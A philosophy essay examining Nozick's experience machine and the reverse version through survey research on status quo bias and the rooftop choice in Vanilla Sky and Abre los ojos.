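Ogasawara replies that a fuller story can show us what else we should have asked, and one of Ogasawara's own additions to Nozick's case is an example. Suppose someone stands beside the tank and touches the forehead of the person floating inside, who feels nothing. There still seems to be some relationship between the two, and anyone who thinks that something matters besides how life feels from the inside should be slow to dismiss it. Nozick wrote nothing about visitors to the tank, so his readers have no reason to think about them.

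In *Vanilla Sky*, the real Sofia is outside the tank. She comes to David's memorial, can't bear it and leaves, and according to Tech Support she never forgets their one night together. Meanwhile, David dreams that she loves him. While she lives, that belief may well be true, although the Sofia in his dream feels nothing and he doesn't know the real one is grieving. Nozick claimed in 1989 that we value being connected to reality, and that merely having true beliefs is not enough. David's belief is a good test of that claim because it is true by luck and connects him to nobody. If it seems to do him no good, Nozick was probably right.

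## Does the choice to wake up show that reality matters to us?

Nozick asked people living ordinary lives whether they would enter the machine. On the roof, the man from Life Extension asks César and David, who are already inside one, whether they want to stay. They can return to a repaired dream with Sofía in it, or wake in a century where they know nobody. Both men jump, apparently giving up a happy illusion for a real life, as Nozick would expect.

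Adam Kolber introduced this reverse experience machine in a 1994 article. He asked whether you would leave a machine you were already connected to, knowing that you would lose a good deal of pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both versions offer a choice between pleasure and reality and differ only in where you start. Anyone who refuses Nozick's machine because reality matters more should therefore leave Kolber's. If people refuse both to enter and to leave, their attachment to reality can't explain both answers.

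### What people choose

Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the case than Weijers had, and 71% of their subjects refused, compared with 84% of his.

Felipe De Brigard tested the reverse case on undergraduates in a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* In his scenario, as retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologizes for a mix-up, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard varied what the students were told about their life outside the program, and gave each version to about two dozen of them.

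| What you learn about your real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| You are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| It is not at all like the life you have experienced so far | 41% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 54% |

Summaries tend to repeat the lowest figure without its context. The encyclopedia, for example, reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% but doesn't mention that waking up meant being in prison. Three of the 24 students chose to wake up, and plenty of people who care about reality would choose not to in that case.

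The Monaco result is more surprising. Those students could have had reality, wealth and artistic success together, and half of them chose to stay where they were. The drop from 84% is hard to measure, though, because De Brigard never asked his students Nozick's own question, so his groups have to be compared with Weijers's.

### Preferring what we already have

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the state one believes one is already in. Psychologists have also found it in more ordinary decisions. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a study in which students who filled out a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. About half of them should have received the item they liked less, but only about 10% accepted a free swap. Researchers also offered two groups of electricity customers six combinations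 of price and reliability. About 60% of each group picked the combination labeled as their current one, and only 6% picked the other group's.

Weijers links this to the finding that we weigh a possible loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose someone cares only about pleasure, and an ordinary life scores 60 for pleasure while a machine life scores 100. When they consider Nozick's offer, they feel the loss of 60 as 120, which outweighs the gain of 100, so they refuse. Once inside, they would feel the loss of 100 as 200 and refuse to leave. This person gives both common answers without valuing reality at all.

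However, Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reverse case moves the bias to the other side, because the machine is now the status quo. If familiarity makes too many people refuse Nozick's machine, it also makes too few leave De Brigard's. *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* therefore shows that the starting point matters, but not how much people would value reality without one.

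Basil Smith (2011) doubted that this is a bias. Someone who leaves the machine loses particular people and places, and it is not irrational to want to keep them. His subjects were a more varied group than De Brigard's students, and 71% of them preferred to stay in a version that stressed having to start life over in reality.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he reports asking 140 Americans about a machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life but no contact with any real person. 58% said staying out would be best for themselves. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. The participants would never see their loved ones again, but could meet enhanced copies of them inside the machine. Only 32% said staying out would be best. Many people who choose reality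 are evidently thinking of the people in it, and many of them would accept copies if the originals were gone.

### A stranger called Boris

Weijers also designed a case in which neither option is more familiar. Boris, a stranger, has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. Of 77 students who read this, 55% said the machine would be best for him.

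A result of 55% from so few people is compatible with an even split, and Weijers concludes only that the case gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. The case also differs from Nozick's in more than the status quo. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports that removing distractions from Nozick's description raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger rather than oneself added another 12 points, as did dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change is purely about the status quo, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real here, but it accounts for only part of the majority against Nozick's machine.

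The students who chose the machine for Boris needn't be hedonists either. His life there would be far more enjoyable, so they may think that reality is good for him but that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. He thinks De Brigard's results suggest that many people hold it, because far more students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

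In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) separate two criticisms of Nozick's argument. The first is that there is no longer a vast majority who prefer reality once researchers fix flaws in the scenario. The second is that even where there is such a majority, the importance of reality is not the best explanation, because reversing the status quo changes so many answers. The surveys support the first criticism better than the second. The large majority against the machine disappears, but roughly a third to a half of people still choose reality when it means less pleasure or when their families are no longer in it.

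Acceptance also rose, from 29% to 53%, when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The encyclopedia's objection is that this is a different choice, because the pill changes how you feel without giving you a false picture of the world. If so, the result supports Nozick, since people were more willing to accept artificial pleasure when they could keep reality.

More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias, and adds risk aversion as another cause. Economists have meanwhile tested the question without an experience machine. In an experiment that Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered as *Red or Blue Pill?*, participants make decisions for another participant, "Alex", who may be wrong about whether he is getting what he wants. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know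 May Hurt You*, reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as dependent only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave the facts some weight. The stakes are tiny compared with a lifetime in an experience machine, but status quo bias can't easily explain the result, because nobody had to abandon a life.

### What David gives up

David's choice to wake is unusual by the standards of these surveys. The repaired dream offers him New York, his friend and Sofia. If he wakes, everyone he knew will be dead and his money won't last. In two similar survey cases, only 41% chose De Brigard's unfamiliar reality and 32% chose Weijers's reality without family or friends. He can't be waking to keep his relationships, and status quo bias ought to favour the dream, which is more familiar.

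This seems to favor Nozick, but the status quo has a weaker pull on David than on De Brigard's students, who imagine leaving a life that is going on normally. When David reaches the roof, his life consists of a cell, a mask and a murder charge, and both of his options would take him out of it.

David had already faced this choice when he signed the contract with Life Extension, and that time he gave up reality for the dream. If jumping off the roof shows that reality matters to him, signing seems to show that it doesn't. Rowland's pleasure-weighted view can explain both decisions: David values reality, but not enough to endure constant headaches and loneliness for it. His state of mind may also have mattered. In Weijers's survey, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to choose the machine, although Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting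 for their number.

### Other reasons to jump

A hedonist could explain the jump without mentioning the value of reality. David's dream has already turned into a nightmare once, and Life Extension, which let that happen, now promises that it has fixed the problem. If he thinks the dream will probably go wrong again, waking may be the more pleasant option. This is the most damaging rival explanation, because nothing in the rooftop scene rules it out. Risk aversion could also lead him to wake, if he trusts future doctors more than he trusts the company.

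The prospect of a repaired face explains less of David's choice to wake up. He can have an undamaged face in the dream too, and it would look and feel just as good to him. If he wants the real one more, he cares about something besides how his life feels. But the doctors' ability to repair his face does make waking easier to choose, and he would have shown more attachment to reality by choosing it with the face that drove him to the overdose.

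David might also find it hard to enjoy Sofia's company now that he knows she is an illusion. Life Extension, which has already made him forget the overdose, could presumably make him forget the roof too. The knowledge would then not spoil his happiness after he returned, but he would still have it when he made the decision, and the thought of going back might repel him. People avoid dentists because of much smaller discomforts. The encyclopedia suggests that a similar dislike of short-term distress may influence answers to Nozick's question, although he told readers to disregard it.

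David may also choose to wake up out of guilt. He has treated Julie and Sofia badly, and in the dream he has killed a woman, so he may feel that he doesn't deserve a happy ending there. If so, he jumps for a moral reason, and his choice isn't evidence about which life would be better for him. It would be an odd atonement, though, since he can't make amends to anyone by waking up 150 years later.

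An alternative ending on the 2015 Blu-ray of *Vanilla Sky* gives David a clearer motive. McCabe, the psychologist, follows him into a restroom and insists that the company is a fraud and that his case is going to trial. David hears the Beach Boys' "Good Vibrations", and McCabe tries to convince him there is no music. On the roof, McCabe pleads with him until he collapses in despair. David tells Sofia he loves her but "can't settle for a dream", and jumps, screaming that he wants to wake up.

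The word "settle" makes fear a less likely motive. People settle for something acceptable that falls short of what they want, so the word doesn't fit returning to a nightmare. The line and everything he gives up make it plausible that this David wants a real life for its own sake. The theatrical version doesn't include the line, so the line is weaker evidence about the David in that version.

### What David wants and what is good for him

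Even if David does want reality for its own sake, he is a fictional character, and his writers decided what he wants. We therefore can't count the two characters' decisions to jump as evidence alongside the answers real people gave in De Brigard's survey.

A viewer's reaction is better evidence than David's choice, because viewers are real people. But someone who is glad that David jumps may be relieved that the nightmare is over, or may admire his courage. Viewers also take themselves to be awake, so they want him to have the kind of life they already have. They judge on behalf of a stranger, as Weijers's students did for Boris, but they have first spent an hour watching the machine ruin that stranger's life.

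Approval also doesn't settle what is good for a person. On one common theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If David wants a real life, waking is good for him. But on the same theory, the dream is better for anyone who prefers it, and some people do. Nozick didn't mean the value of reality to depend on what anyone wants, so David's preference supports Nozick's view only to the extent that the argument from the best explanation works, and the surveys have weakened that argument.

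### Two lives that feel the same

Comparing a real life with a machine life that feels identical is one way around status quo bias, because nobody has to leave the life they already have. Eden Lin (2016) also defends the comparison because the two lives differ only in their relation to reality. In Roger Crisp's version (2006), the person in the real life writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries, and the person on the machine only seems to.

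When Rowland rewrote the Boris case so that both futures would be equally happy, a large majority of his subjects chose the real life. In reply to the complaint that they couldn't answer "it makes no difference", he points out that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote anything to that effect when asked to explain, and argues that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two options.

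The second part of that reply faces what critics call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99% sure hedonism is true, and give a 1% chance to the view that contact with reality adds 20 points to a life. If both lives contain 100 points of pleasure, the expected value of the real one is 100 + 0.01 × 20, or 100.2, so you should choose it over the machine even though you are almost certain it is no better. Indifferent people therefore wouldn't split evenly if they had even a slight doubt about hedonism. If you were offered Nozick's original trade of 60 points outside against 100 inside, you would score reality at 60.2 and plug in.

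Choosing the real life when it requires no sacrifice thus shows very little about how much someone values reality. Crisp and Lin can avoid part of this objection by asking which life is better rather than which one you would choose, because someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should answer that the two are probably equally good. But Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that moral considerations influence that judgment too. The real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world, and we may rate that life higher because it is admirable, when the question was how good it is for the person living it.

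The films pose a different problem from Crisp's. David's two futures would feel nothing alike, since one contains Sofia and the other contains strangers and a shortage of money, so the scene cannot isolate the value of reality. But David has to make a sacrifice to choose reality, which Rowland's subjects did not have to do when they chose on Boris's behalf, and this makes his choice better evidence of wanting it.

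### Whether he wakes

Both films end with the instruction to open one's eyes, but following it doesn't guarantee that one is awake. At the start of *Abre los ojos*, a woman's voice tells César the same thing. He gets up, drives into a deserted Madrid, and then wakes again. The voice he hears after his jump at the end could also be the start of another dream. The alternative ending of *Vanilla Sky* is more reassuring, since David wakes in a bed and the voice adds that he is going to be fine.

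César's choice reveals the same preference whether or not he actually wakes, because he made it believing that he would. But if Nozick is right, whether he wakes does affect how well his life goes. Suppose that the company can't revive him and instead gives him a flawless dream of the year 2145, with a repaired face and new friends, and that he never finds out. On Nozick's view, though not on a hedonist's, César is worse off because he has missed the real life he jumped for.
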